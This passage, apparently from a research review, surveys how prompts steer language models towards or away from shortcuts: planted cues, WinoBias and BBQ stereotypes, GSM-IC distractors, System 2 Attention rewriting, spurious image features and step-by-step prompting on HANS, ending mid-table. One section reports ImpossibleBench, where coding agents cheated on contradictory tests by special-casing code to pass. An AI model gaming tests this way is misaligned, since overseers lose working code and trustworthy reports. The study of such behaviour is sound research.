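Si, Friedman and colleagues next changed the prompts to favour one feature. They replaced 0 and 1 with meaningful label words, such as "negative" and "positive", or began the prompt with an instruction describing the intended rule. In other prompts, they added a fixed explanation to each demonstration, for example that the review ends with an exclamation mark, so the answer is 1. Finally, they replaced half of the demonstrations with disambiguating examples, in which the two features disagree and the label follows the intended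 one.

The table shows the average h-accuracy for the intended feature and the change in points from each method. The averages for the usual task leave out sentiment, where the models had little room to improve.

| Change to the prompt | Towards the usual task, davinci | Towards the usual task, text-davinci-002 | Towards the alternative, davinci | Towards the alternative, text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
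| None | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Meaningful label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions had almost no effect on davinci but were the best way to steer text-davinci-002 towards the usual task. So whether an instruction works depends on the model's earlier training, even though adding one changes only the prompt.

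Disambiguating examples came first in only one of the four columns, even though they are the only method that gives the model new evidence about the rule. On the yes/no questions, they raised davinci's h1-accuracy from 38.2% to 54.1%, while writing "yes" and "no" in place of 1 and 0 raised it to 68.8%. This fits the Bayesian account, in which demonstrations mainly help a model identify a task it has already learned.

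A model could keep a strong preference for one feature even when many demonstrations contradicted it. When text-davinci-002 had to label reviews by their final punctuation mark, half of the demonstrations had labels that contradicted the review's sentiment, yet it followed punctuation on only 2.0% of the test items. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) describes similar behavior in newer small models, which gave the correct answer to the usual task when the instruction asked for something else.

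### Why word overlap was hard to steer

Word overlap in natural language inference is the cue that HANS tests, so these results are the most relevant to shortcuts. The table gives h-accuracy for the feature the prompt was meant to favour.

| Change to the prompt | Towards entailment, davinci | Towards entailment, text-davinci-002 | Towards overlap, davinci | Towards overlap, text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
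| None | 30.5 | 60.8 | 69.5 | 39.2 |
| Meaningful label words | 29.4 | 64.6 | 62.9 | 36.1 |
| Instruction | 37.9 | 70.9 | 63.3 | 35.4 |
| Explanations | 44.5 | 66.4 | 50.0 | 42.3 |
| Disambiguating examples | 54.9 | 73.1 | 68.9 | 51.9 |

A user who wants the model to avoid the shortcut needs to steer it towards entailment, which is whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Disambiguating examples did this best for both models. They largely removed davinci's preference for overlap, but it still judged entailment not much better than chance, at 54.9%. With the same kind of examples, text-davinci-002 still gave the overlap answer on more than a quarter of the items.

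Attempts to steer the models towards word overlap mostly failed. The instruction asked the model to check whether all the words in the second sentence also appear in the first, which is a simple task for a person. With this instruction, both models followed the overlap rule slightly less often than before. Adding explanations brought davinci to 50.0%, the score a model would get by giving the same answer to every item. By contrast, meaningful label words raised text-davinci-002 from 28.7% to 95.5% when the intended rule was to tell government documents from fiction.

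Si, Friedman and colleagues suspect that overlap is harder for models to recognise than features related to meaning. But davinci used overlap, or something correlated with it, on 69.5% of items without being told to. A model can apparently respond to a cue without being able to apply a description of it. If so, naming a shortcut in the prompt may not be enough for the model to find it.

### Composition and order in the pronoun experiment

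The planted cue can also be a social stereotype, as in the pronoun experiment that Si, Gan and colleagues ran on GPT-3 in 2022. They used WinoBias, a set of sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. The harder sentences require knowledge of the world to tell whom the pronoun refers to, as in "The carpenter paid the cleaner because she had finished the job", while grammar is enough in the easier ones, as in "The carpenter met the cleaner and thanked her". Half of the sentences fit gender stereotypes about the occupations, and the other half go against them.

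The balanced prompt had four demonstrations from each combination of type and stereotype. The table shows accuracy on the harder sentences for that prompt, with its demonstrations in three different orders, and for prompts whose 16 demonstrations all came from a single combination of the harder type and one stereotype.

| Demonstrations | Sentences that fit the stereotype | Sentences against it | Gap |
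|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, in random order | 89.2 | 81.1 | 8.1 |
| Balanced, stereotyped ones last | 89.5 | 76.3 | 13.2 |
| Balanced, counter-stereotyped ones last | 94.2 | 73.2 | 21.0 |
| All stereotyped | 93.4 | 42.4 | 51.0 |
| All counter-stereotyped | 50.8 | 80.8 | −30.0 |

Compared with the balanced prompt, stereotyped demonstrations raised accuracy by 4.2 points on sentences that fit the stereotype and lowered it by 38.7 points on sentences that went against it. Testing only on sentences that fit the stereotype would have made the stereotyped prompt look slightly better. With only counter-stereotyped demonstrations, GPT-3 was right on 50.8% of the sentences that fit the stereotype, about as accurate as guessing between the two occupations. It was also slightly less accurate than with the balanced prompt in random order on sentences that went against the stereotype, even though the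 demonstrations resembled those sentences.

The mix of sentence types mattered too. Sixteen counter-stereotyped demonstrations of the easier type left a gap of 17.3 points in favour of the stereotype on the harder sentences. Part of the balanced prompt's advantage may therefore come from showing the model how to handle hard sentences rather than from cancelling out the stereotype.

The effect of order is harder to explain, because the gap grew to 21.0 points when the counter-stereotyped examples came last. If GPT-3 simply followed the latest examples, the gap should have shrunk or reversed. Si, Gan and colleagues recommend shuffling the demonstrations. They found a similar benefit from mixed demonstrations on BBQ, a set of questions about other social groups.

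Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) come closest to repeating this on newer models in *Bias after Prompting*, although their models still predate 2025. For each occupation, they measured the difference between how often a model picks it when the pronoun is male and when it is female. They then averaged the sizes of these differences, so zero means no bias. Llama 3 8B (2024) scored 27.79 without demonstrations, 30.64 with 100 stereotyped demonstrations, 20.55 with 100 counter-stereotyped ones, and 18.25 with a neutral mix. The lowest score, 15.13, came from counter-stereotyped demonstrations that used the most biased occupations more often.

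Some of this improvement came with a loss of accuracy on sentences with a clear answer, from 94.93% without demonstrations to 83.12% with the neutral mix. That mix included ambiguous sentences with the answer "Unknown", and the model may have learned to give that answer too often.

The demonstrations also changed the size of the bias more than its pattern. Across occupations, the bias with demonstrations still correlated at 0.90 or higher with the bias Sivakumar and colleagues measured in Llama 3's ordinary text prediction. The occupations the model most associated with one gender mostly stayed the same.

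### From artificial cues to natural ones

An artificial cue allows a controlled experiment because the experimenter chooses where it appears and knows that it doesn't affect the right answer. The drops that Tang and colleagues measured therefore show that a prompt can create a shortcut without changing the model's weights. The experiment didn't measure how often ordinary prompts do this. A user is unlikely to write "This is a shortcut." after every positive example, and could easily delete it.

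Another difference is that natural cues may influence a model before it sees any demonstrations. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) uses the term "bias polarity" for the answer that a cue inclines a model towards. High word overlap, for example, inclines it towards "follows". A meaningless sentence should have almost no polarity until the demonstrations give it one, while overlap may already have a strong polarity from training. Removing overlap from the demonstrations would not remove the polarity learned in training, so success against an artificial cue may not carry over to natural ones.

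Some planted cues are closer to the natural kind. Tang and colleagues also put the demonstrations of one label in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible, and this too caused a noticeable drop. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, used length, filling a prompt with the longest examples of one label and the shortest of the other. They tested five models of up to 8 billion parameters, the newest being Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell on items whose length didn't match that of the demonstrations with the same label. On HANS, an average length difference of about three tokens was enough to cause a drop.

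The length cue generally began to have an effect at around eight demonstrations, and adding more usually strengthened that effect. More demonstrations had weakened the effect of the planted sentence, possibly because an added sentence is obvious immediately, whereas a difference in average length only becomes clear over several examples. Schoch and Ji also varied the size of OPT from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters and found no consistent effect on how much the models relied on length.

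Chance alone can produce cues like these in a short prompt. If half of all texts have a feature, whatever their label, that feature has a 1 in 8 chance of perfectly separating the labels in a prompt with two examples of each, and texts have many such features. With eight examples of each label, the chance falls to about 1 in 33,000. Extra random demonstrations therefore protect against accidental cues, but not against a cue that is present throughout the dataset they come from.

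Demonstrations can also counteract a shortcut the model learned in training. Schoch and Ji fine-tuned models on 200 examples each so that they relied on length, then prompted them with 16 demonstrations. Randomly chosen demonstrations counteracted the length shortcut. Demonstrations that reversed the relation between length and label overcorrected, and the models learned the reversed cue instead. Prompting alone worked here, though a shortcut learned from 200 examples may be much easier to override than one from pretraining.

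*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports a similar benefit in models that reason at length before answering. The models predicted students' grades from several facts about them, and hours of study was the useful one. Without demonstrations, longer reasoning led some models to rely on plausible but wrong features. With demonstrations, the predictions followed hours of study more closely at every length of reasoning, and all the models made smaller errors. These demonstrations contained real data, so they provided evidence against the misleading features.

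No one appears to have published a repeat of either the planted-sentence experiment or the two-rule experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Current models still learn from patterns in demonstrations. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus on tracking positions on a graph of fruit names. The models were told to reply with one word and no explanation. Accuracy rose substantially with the number of demonstrations, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% with 32. The task contained no misleading cue, so it doesn't show whether these models would follow a planted one.

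## Trials of instructions to ignore a cue

When demonstrations were consistent with two rules, an instruction describing the intended rule steered text-davinci-002 but had little effect on the older davinci. Other researchers have tried instructions that tell the model what to ignore, such as an irrelevant sentence, a stereotype or a user's opinion. These instructions need no training data and take a minute to write, so they would be a convenient remedy if they worked.

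### One irrelevant sentence in an arithmetic problem

School arithmetic problems rarely contain a number that the solution doesn't need, so using every number in the text often gives the right answer. This rule fails when a problem includes an irrelevant number. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and inserted one irrelevant sentence before each final question. A problem of this kind might read "Tom has 4 pens and buys 3 more. Tom's sister is 9 years old. How many pens does Tom have now?" The sister's age doesn't affect the answer, which is 7.

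Their templates varied the sentence's topic, whether it mentioned someone connected to a character in the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to the problem's other numbers. This gave a dataset of 58,052 versions, called GSM-IC, and they tested on a sample of 4,000. They report the share of versions solved and a much stricter score, the share of the 100 original problems for which the model solved every sampled version.

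The table gives both scores for code-davinci-002 with one demonstration in the prompt. With least-to-most prompts, the model first splits the problem into smaller questions. With program prompts, it writes Python code, which an interpreter runs.

| Condition | Step-by-step, versions solved | Step-by-step, every version | Least-to-most, versions solved | Least-to-most, every version | Program, versions solved | Program, every version |
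|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 95.0 | – | 94.0 | – | 83.0 | – |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 72.4 | 6 | 77.5 | 18 | 54.4 | 5 |
| With the instruction | 77.8 | 15 | 80.6 | 25 | 56.7 | 6 |
| With a distractor in the demonstration | 76.8 | 14 | 80.7 | 28 | 62.2 | 9 |
| With both | 78.1 | 17 | 82.8 | 28 | 63.2 | 12 |
| Majority vote of 20 answers | 88.1 | 30 | 93.4 | 45 | 74.6 | 13 |

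The instruction was "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." With step-by-step prompting, the irrelevant sentence lowered the score by 22.6 points, and the instruction recovered 5.4. A demonstration containing an irrelevant sentence recovered 4.4, and using both recovered 5.7, so the two changes seem to have much the same effect. Text-davinci-003, which had further training in following instructions, benefited even less, gaining 2.9 points with step-by-step prompts and 0.4 with least-to-most prompts.

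Majority voting, in which the model writes 20 solutions with some randomness and the most common answer is used, recovered 15.7 points. It leaves the prompt and the weights unchanged but takes twenty times as much output. With step-by-step prompting, voting raised accuracy on the original problems only from 95 to 96 percent, so most of its gain with that prompt came from fewer errors caused by the distracting text. Even the best combination solved every version of only 45 of the 100 problems.

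Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved. Some of the drop might therefore come from any change in wording, since a model that solved a problem by luck may fail a reworded version. That can't explain the whole drop, because accuracy also depended on the topic of the added sentence. With step-by-step prompting, code-davinci-002 solved 80.7% of versions with an off-topic sentence and 63.1% of versions with one on the problem's topic.

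The instruction did little harm on problems without a planted distractor. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 58.8% on ordinary GSM8K problems and rose from 77.6% to 78.7% on SVAMP, another arithmetic set. The instruction helped only slightly on passages that naturally contain irrelevant material, adding between 1.0 and 2.6 points on questions about football reports, depending on the model and prompt.

The model did better on GSM8K with four ordinary demonstrations in the prompt than with one. But when the prompt also included the instruction, the model solved 70.6% of the longer GSM-IC problems with four demonstrations, compared with 76.0% with one. Shi and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the longer prompt.

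### An instruction against stereotypes

A distracted model uses a sentence it should ignore, but a model can also ignore something it should use. GSM-IC hardly tests for the second error because the sentence it adds is always irrelevant. The BBQ questions that Si and colleagues gave to GPT-3 test for both errors.

Each BBQ question offers one answer that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one such as "Cannot be determined". For example, a passage might describe an old man and a young man who missed a train, followed by the question "Who forgot the time?" The ambiguous version gives no evidence of who forgot, so the right answer is "Cannot be determined". The clear version includes that information. BBQ has equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions, so the table includes the mean of the two accuracies. The bias score is 0 when the model doesn't lean towards the stereotype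 and 100 when it always follows it.

| Prompt | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | Mean | Bias score, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 60.5 | 43.2 | 51.9 | 3.7 |
| Ambiguous, stereotyped answers | 2.6 | 97.3 | 50.0 | 24.7 |
| Ambiguous, counter-stereotyped answers | 2.5 | 97.0 | 49.8 | 23.6 |
| Ambiguous, stereotyped answers, plus instruction | 96.6 | 51.5 | 74.1 | 1.9 |
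| Ambiguous, "cannot be determined" answers | 99.9 | 13.2 | 56.6 | 0.0 |
| Balanced mix | 96.8 | 76.0 | 86.4 | 2.4 |

Each prompt with demonstrations had eight of them. In the second row, all eight were ambiguous questions with the stereotyped answer marked as correct. GPT-3 then almost never chose "Cannot be determined", so it got nearly every ambiguous question wrong and nearly every clear one right. Reversing the answers in the demonstrations made almost no difference, and the model still favoured the stereotype. Apparently, both prompts taught it to always name somebody, and the stereotypes came from its earlier training.

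Si and colleagues then put an instruction before each test question to treat people from different groups equally and to choose the unknown option when there isn't enough information. Accuracy rose by 94.0 points on ambiguous questions and fell by 45.8 on clear ones. GPT-3 chose "Cannot be determined" far more often, including when the passage gave the answer.

The instruction still raised overall accuracy by about 24 points over the biased prompt. But it seems to have changed how often the model abstained more than how well it judged when to abstain. The instruction's second sentence might have had this effect alone, since it recommends a particular option, but the trial didn't test the two sentences separately. If the test had included only ambiguous questions, the instruction would have looked almost completely successful.

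Without any instruction, the balanced demonstrations did as well on ambiguous questions and 24.5 points better on clear ones. They included both kinds of question and both kinds of answer, so they showed the model when to abstain and when not to. But they require labelled examples of each kind, which the instruction does not. The instruction was also tested under harder conditions, alongside eight demonstrations that contradicted it.

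### Coding agents and faulty tests

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs. It usually checks its work against unit tests, short programs that compare the code's output with the expected result. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered such tests to contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires it to reject 7. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, for instance by adding a special case for 7, so the pass rate measures how often the agent cheats.

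This is a shortcut in a looser sense than in the other experiments. Passing tests normally goes with correct code, and here it doesn't. But the agent can read both the specification and the test, and it needs to know which takes priority. It isn't following a statistical cue that it may be unable to identify.

The study compared four prompts, all of which forbade changing the tests:

- Prompt A asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests.
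- Prompt B left out the request to pass the tests.
- Prompt C asked the agent to report faulty tests and said that a correct program matters more than passing them.
- Prompt D told the agent to stop if a test contradicted the specification, explain the fault and not shape the code to pass.

On contest-style problems with contradictory tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 (both 2025) cheated more than 85% of the time with prompts A and B. Removing the request to pass every test wasn't enough by itself to prevent the cheating, even though that request made prompt A contradictory. With prompt D, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The four prompts made no significant difference to performance on the original, solvable problems.

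The same kind of wording had much less effect on larger tasks drawn from real software projects. Replacing a prompt like B with the strict one lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Zhong and colleagues then let the agent submit a fixed phrase to end the run and ask for human help. GPT-5's rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This goes slightly beyond prompting, because the software around the model has to stop when it receives the phrase.

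Like the instruction on BBQ, the more effective changes told the model what to do instead of taking the shortcut. They did less harm here, since performance on the solvable tasks fell relatively little. An explicit instruction is also a natural remedy when two stated goals conflict, so the drop from over 85% to 1% is weak evidence about whether a model can follow an instruction to disregard word overlap, which it may not recognise as the reason for its answer.

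### Deleting the cue before answering

An instruction leaves the cue in the prompt, where it can still influence the answer. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, have the model remove it first. In the first step, the model receives the user's text and a request to extract only the unbiased or relevant part, along with the question. In the second step, the model answers from the extracted text alone. If x is the original text and x′ the rewritten one, then

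x′ = the model's output for (rewriting instruction + x)

answer = the model's output for x′

*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) points out that the method only uses a model to rewrite the text. It therefore counts as prompting alone, although it needs two calls to the model. Despite its name, the method doesn't change the attention mechanism, the part of the network that determines how much each word influences the others.

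Weston and Sukhbaatar gave LLaMA-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model from Meta, 200 trivia questions to which the user had added an opinion, such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure." The opinion was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. GPT-4 graded the answers.

| What the model received before answering | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question with the opinion | 62.8 |
| The same, plus "Answer in an unbiased way" | 71.7 |
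| Rewritten text together with the original | 74.5 |
| Rewritten text only | 80.3 |
| Question without the opinion | 82.0 |

The last row shows roughly what perfect removal would achieve. The opinion lowered accuracy by 19.2 points, of which the plain instruction recovered 8.9 and rewriting recovered 17.5. With the plain instruction, the model still followed the user, answering correctly 92% of the time when the user suggested the correct answer and only 38% when the user suggested a wrong one. In the third row, the model had a clean version of the question, but leaving the opinion in the prompt still lowered accuracy by 5.8 points.

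Rewriting also helped on GSM-IC, where it raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% with on-topic distractors and by about 12 points with random ones. Instructing the model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently improve accuracy in this trial. Shi and colleagues had found modest gains from such an instruction, but LLaMA-2 received no demonstrations here, and code-davinci-002 had gained only 1.5 points without them.

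Rewriting can fail because the model that rewrites the text has to read the cue first. If a distractor looks relevant, the model may copy it into the new version. When the user had suggested a wrong answer, accuracy was slightly lower on the rewritten question than on the clean one, which suggests that the user's suggestion still had some influence. Weston and Sukhbaatar acknowledge that removal doesn't always succeed.

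The model may also delete something the answer depends on, and the second step can't recover it. Keeping the original text would protect against this, but the table shows it also brings back part of the problem. Weston and Sukhbaatar also noticed copying errors, especially in weaker models, but didn't measure how common they were.

In another experiment, the user asked for comments on an argument and said whether they liked it. GPT-4 rated the neutrality of the comments from 0 to 5. The score was 2.23 with the opinion in the prompt, 3.0 without it and 3.82 with the rewritten prompt. Rewriting scored highest, possibly because it also removed slanted wording from the argument itself. A user who wanted comments on that wording might be unhappy with the more neutral response.

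Rewriting can't help with word overlap, because the shared words are part of the problem the model has to solve. The same is often true of pictures, where the misleading object is part of the scene.

### Warnings about misleading features in pictures

Models that take both images and text can also rely on shortcuts. For example, a model may see an umbrella and answer that it is raining, although the picture shows sunshine. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 multiple-choice questions of this kind in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. They began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and kept those where both GPT-4o and human annotators identified a misleading feature as the cause. They then generated pictures with and without the feature, and kept a question only if accuracy was at least 30 points lower with the feature for at least one of three models.

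They compared a plain prompt, a step-by-step prompt and a warning. The warning said that the image might contain spurious features associated with some of the options, and asked the model to describe these features and then answer without using them. It didn't say what the features were. The table separately lists the original pictures, the generated ones with the feature, and ordinary questions from the same sources.

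| Model and prompt | Original pictures | Generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 16.1 | 42.9 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step | 25.0 | 48.4 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o, warning | 41.9 | 58.1 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, plain | 35.5 | 29.8 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, step-by-step | 33.1 | 38.2 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, warning | 50.0 | 52.5 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, plain | 37.9 | 41.8 | 70.2 |
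| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, step-by-step | 37.9 | 48.8 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, warning | 51.6 | 56.9 | 72.2 |

GPT-4o's gain of 26 points on the original pictures is probably inflated. It had already got these questions wrong, so almost any change to its answers should raise its score. This problem affects the other two models much less, and the warning raised their scores by about 14 points.

The warning also makes the model write something before it answers, so step-by-step prompting is the fairer comparison. The warning beat step-by-step prompting by 14 to 17 points on the original pictures and by 8 to 14 points on the generated ones. Telling a model that a misleading feature may be present seems to help more than just asking it to reason.

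Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that prompting is unlikely to be a general solution. The best result on the original pictures is only about 11 points above the 40.7% expected from random guessing. Even with the warning, all three models scored at least 19 points lower on these pictures than on ordinary questions.

The warning appears to barely lower accuracy on ordinary questions, but this result depends on the baseline. With a plain prompt, Qwen2.5-VL scored 70.2% on ordinary questions in this comparison and 79.8% in the paper's main evaluation. Measured against the higher score, the warning would lower accuracy by 7.6 points.

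Fine-tuning on generated pictures helped far more. It raised Llama's accuracy from 41.6% to 80.0% on original pictures whose misleading features were absent from the training set, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 73.4% to 56.8%.

### What the author of the prompt has to know

In most of these trials, the people who wrote the instruction knew what the test contained. Shi and colleagues had inserted the irrelevant sentences. The BBQ instruction lists all nine social categories that the benchmark covers. Weston and Sukhbaatar used one rewriting prompt for opinions and another for irrelevant facts, and Zhong and colleagues settled on their strict prompt after repeated attempts to reduce cheating. A user with a new task usually doesn't know which cue will mislead the model, or whether there is one.

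The warning in SpuriVerse requires less prior knowledge because it leaves the model to find the misleading feature, but whoever wrote the warning still had to know that such features were likely. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a prompt that names the feature works better, as one might expect.

GPT-4 suggested possible cues by listing, for each type of object, other things that often appear near it. An object detector then sorted pictures by whether they contained each of these things. The difference in how often a model recognises the object with and without the cue shows how much it depends on that cue. Llama 3.2, for example, recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse.

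The researchers then told each model that the presence or absence of the strongest cue doesn't necessarily indicate whether the object is there. They chose this cue using the same pictures they tested the prompt on, which should have given the prompt an unfair advantage. The table shows how often the models reported the object when it was there, and how often they reported it when the cue was there but the object wasn't.

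| Model and prompt | Object found, cue present | Object found, cue absent | Gap | False reports, cue present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, plain | 98.1 | 91.9 | 6.2 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, cue named | 97.0 | 88.9 | 8.1 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.2, plain | 95.1 | 84.7 | 10.4 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.2, cue named | 95.2 | 85.6 | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6, plain | 91.4 | 85.2 | 6.2 | 12.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6, cue named | 89.6 | 82.7 | 6.9 | 9.5 |

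Naming the cue didn't close the recognition gap in any model, and it made the gap slightly larger in two. It halved Qwen2-VL's false reports, but the model also missed more objects that were there. As with GPT-3 on BBQ, part of the effect looks like a general shift towards one answer, in this case "no".

A longer prompt that listed many possible cues and asked the model to describe the picture first did no better. With it, Llama 3.2 recognised 73.3% of objects even when the cue was present, down from 95.1%.

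The problem may lie partly in how the model encodes the picture before it processes the question. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Qwen2-VL's image encodings alone and found an average gap of similar size, although the object types with large gaps matched only loosely. If the encoding of a hydrant in a warehouse lacks detail, rewording the question can't restore it. But in the umbrella example the sunshine is plainly visible, so a warning may be enough to get the model to use it.

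These prompt trials covered three open models from 2024. The researchers also tested Qwen3.5-9B, released in 2026, but only with plain prompts. It recognised 98.0% of objects with the strongest cue present and 88.2% without it, a gap of 9.8 percentage points, larger than Qwen2-VL's on the same dataset.

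## Trials of step-by-step prompts on shortcut tests

Unlike most instructions to ignore a cue, a step-by-step prompt can be written without knowing what the cue is. It is meant to get the model to write out reasoning that draws on more than the words two sentences share.

### Six cues and four prompts

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested this on a collection of inference problems called Shortcut Suite. Its standard part has 3,000 problems from MNLI. Another 9,000 come from HANS, 3,000 for each of its three heuristics. The last three parts alter the standard problems without changing the right answers:

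- The negation set adds a true but irrelevant statement to the hypothesis, such as "and green is not red".
- The position set repeats a phrase like "and red is red" five times, at the start or end of either sentence.
- The style set puts the premise into the English of the Bible.

Yuan and colleagues tested eight models from 2023, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, with four prompts. The few-shot prompts contained three random MNLI demonstrations, and GPT-4 wrote the reasoning for the step-by-step versions. They conclude that step-by-step prompts notably reduce reliance on shortcuts and that few-shot prompts generally do worse than zero-shot ones.

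The table gives their accuracies averaged over the eight models. The HANS columns combine the three heuristics but separate entailment from non-entailment problems, because only the non-entailment problems show whether a model relies on the shortcut.

| Prompt | Standard | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | HANS, mean of both | Negation | Position | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
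| Zero-shot | 57.8 | 76.7 | 52.0 | 64.4 | 45.4 | 48.8 | 50.8 |
| Few-shot | 60.0 | 88.8 | 38.9 | 63.8 | 43.9 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Zero-shot, step-by-step | 62.7 | 73.6 | 57.2 | 65.4 | 51.3 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| Few-shot, step-by-step | 63.8 | 81.8 | 46.4 | 64.1 | 51.8 | 53.5 | 55.7 |

Without demonstrations, step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points on the negation, position and style sets and by 5 points on the standard problems. Users benefit from the higher accuracy, but the robustness gaps hardly changed. The models seem to have become better at inference in general rather than less sensitive to these three cues.

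On HANS, the four prompts scored within two points of each other when both kinds of problem counted equally. The few-shot prompt did much worse than the zero-shot one on non-entailment problems (38.9% against 52.0%), but it gained almost as much on entailment problems. It mainly made the models answer "entailment" more often. ChatGLM3-6B, the extreme case, gave that answer to every HANS problem.

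### Changes in the preferred label

If a new prompt weakens a model's preference for "entailment", the score on non-entailment problems rises even if the model is no better at telling the two kinds apart. Two numbers help to separate these effects when the halves are of equal size:

balanced accuracy = (entailment accuracy + non-entailment accuracy) / 2

share of "entailment" answers = (entailment accuracy + 100 − non-entailment accuracy) / 2

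The next table applies them to four results from Shortcut Suite. Each cell gives the zero-shot figure without written reasoning, then the figure with it.

| Model and heuristic | Entailment | Non-entailment | Balanced accuracy | Share of "entailment" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B, lexical overlap | 66.9 → 74.4 | 40.7 → 69.7 | 53.8 → 72.1 | 63 → 52 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, subsequence | 99.7 → 52.5 | 6.0 → 56.8 | 52.9 → 54.7 | 97 → 48 |
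| GPT-4, subsequence | 95.8 → 98.0 | 73.5 → 61.3 | 84.7 → 79.7 | 61 → 68 |
| LLaMA-3 70B, constituent | 83.9 → 48.5 | 11.1 → 71.6 | 47.5 → 60.1 | 86 → 38 |

LLaMA-2 70B improved on both halves, so written reasoning did help it with word overlap. LLaMA-2 13B gained 51 points on non-entailment problems but lost 47 on entailment ones. It went from nearly always answering "entailment" to giving that answer about half the time, and its overall accuracy was still close to chance. LLaMA-3 70B showed a mixture of the two effects, gaining 60 points on non-entailment problems but only about 13 across both halves.

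Balanced accuracy isn't a perfect correction either. A model with a very strong preference scores close to 50% even if it can partly tell the two kinds of problem apart. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for yes/no judgements, measures the ability to discriminate separately from the preference:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of entailment problems the model labels "entailment", and F is the share of non-entailment problems it labels the same way. The function z converts each share into the matching point on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the model can't tell the two kinds of problem apart.

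By this measure, LLaMA-2 70B improved from 0.20 to 1.17 on lexical overlap. GPT-4 barely changed on subsequences, from 2.36 to 2.34, so its five-point drop in balanced accuracy seems to reflect a stronger tendency to answer "entailment" rather than a loss of ability. LLaMA-2 13B fell from 1.19 to 0.23, although the 1.19 depends on about five wrong answers among 1,500 entailment problems.

Other changes to a prompt can have the same effect. *Represented but misread* (2026) told models what share of a set of texts was AI-written and asked them whether a person or an AI wrote each one. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% strongly shifted the models towards answering "AI" in most comparisons, but changed d′ by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. Methods that change the model itself can mislead in the same way. In *UNMASK* (2026), a debiasing method called LEACE raised a fine-tuned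 BERT's accuracy on non-entailment overlap problems from about 10% to 50%. But accuracy on entailment problems fell to 72%, compared with over 97% for the other methods, and the overall HANS score rose by only five points.

Label preference also weakens another of Yuan and colleagues' conclusions, that larger models rely more on shortcuts unless they reason in writing. LLaMA-2's zero-shot balanced accuracy on HANS is 53.7% at 7 billion parameters, 57.3% at 13 billion and 56.0% at 70 billion, so it doesn't decline with size. With few-shot prompts the largest model does come last, at 51.3%, because it answered "entailment" almost every time.

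### Demonstrations in which the cue fails

The MNLI demonstrations contained few hints that word overlap can mislead. Yuan and colleagues therefore also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo demonstrations drawn from each shortcut set. They report that these did better than MNLI demonstrations but still worse than none. Their own figures only support this for non-entailment problems in two of the HANS sets. In balanced accuracy, the new demonstrations beat the zero-shot prompt on all three:

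| Prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.7 | 58.5 | 53.9 |
| Demonstrations from MNLI | 66.0 | 57.3 | 53.0 |
| Demonstrations from the shortcut set | 88.3 | 69.0 | 58.7 |

They also raised accuracy on the negation, position and style sets by 4 to 11 points over the zero-shot prompt. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) had reported a similar pattern on HANS, where a much earlier model did clearly better when the demonstrations came from the same distribution as the test. This gain resembles the benefit of disambiguating examples in the two-rule experiment, and both require labelled problems on which the cue fails.

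### A trial in which written reasoning made things worse

Mueller and colleagues, who ran the auxiliary verb test described earlier, also tested ten models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families on HANS. Every prompt included eight MNLI demonstrations, and the step-by-step version added handwritten reasoning about the syntax of the sentences to them. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

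| Model | Entailment | Non-entailment | Balanced accuracy |
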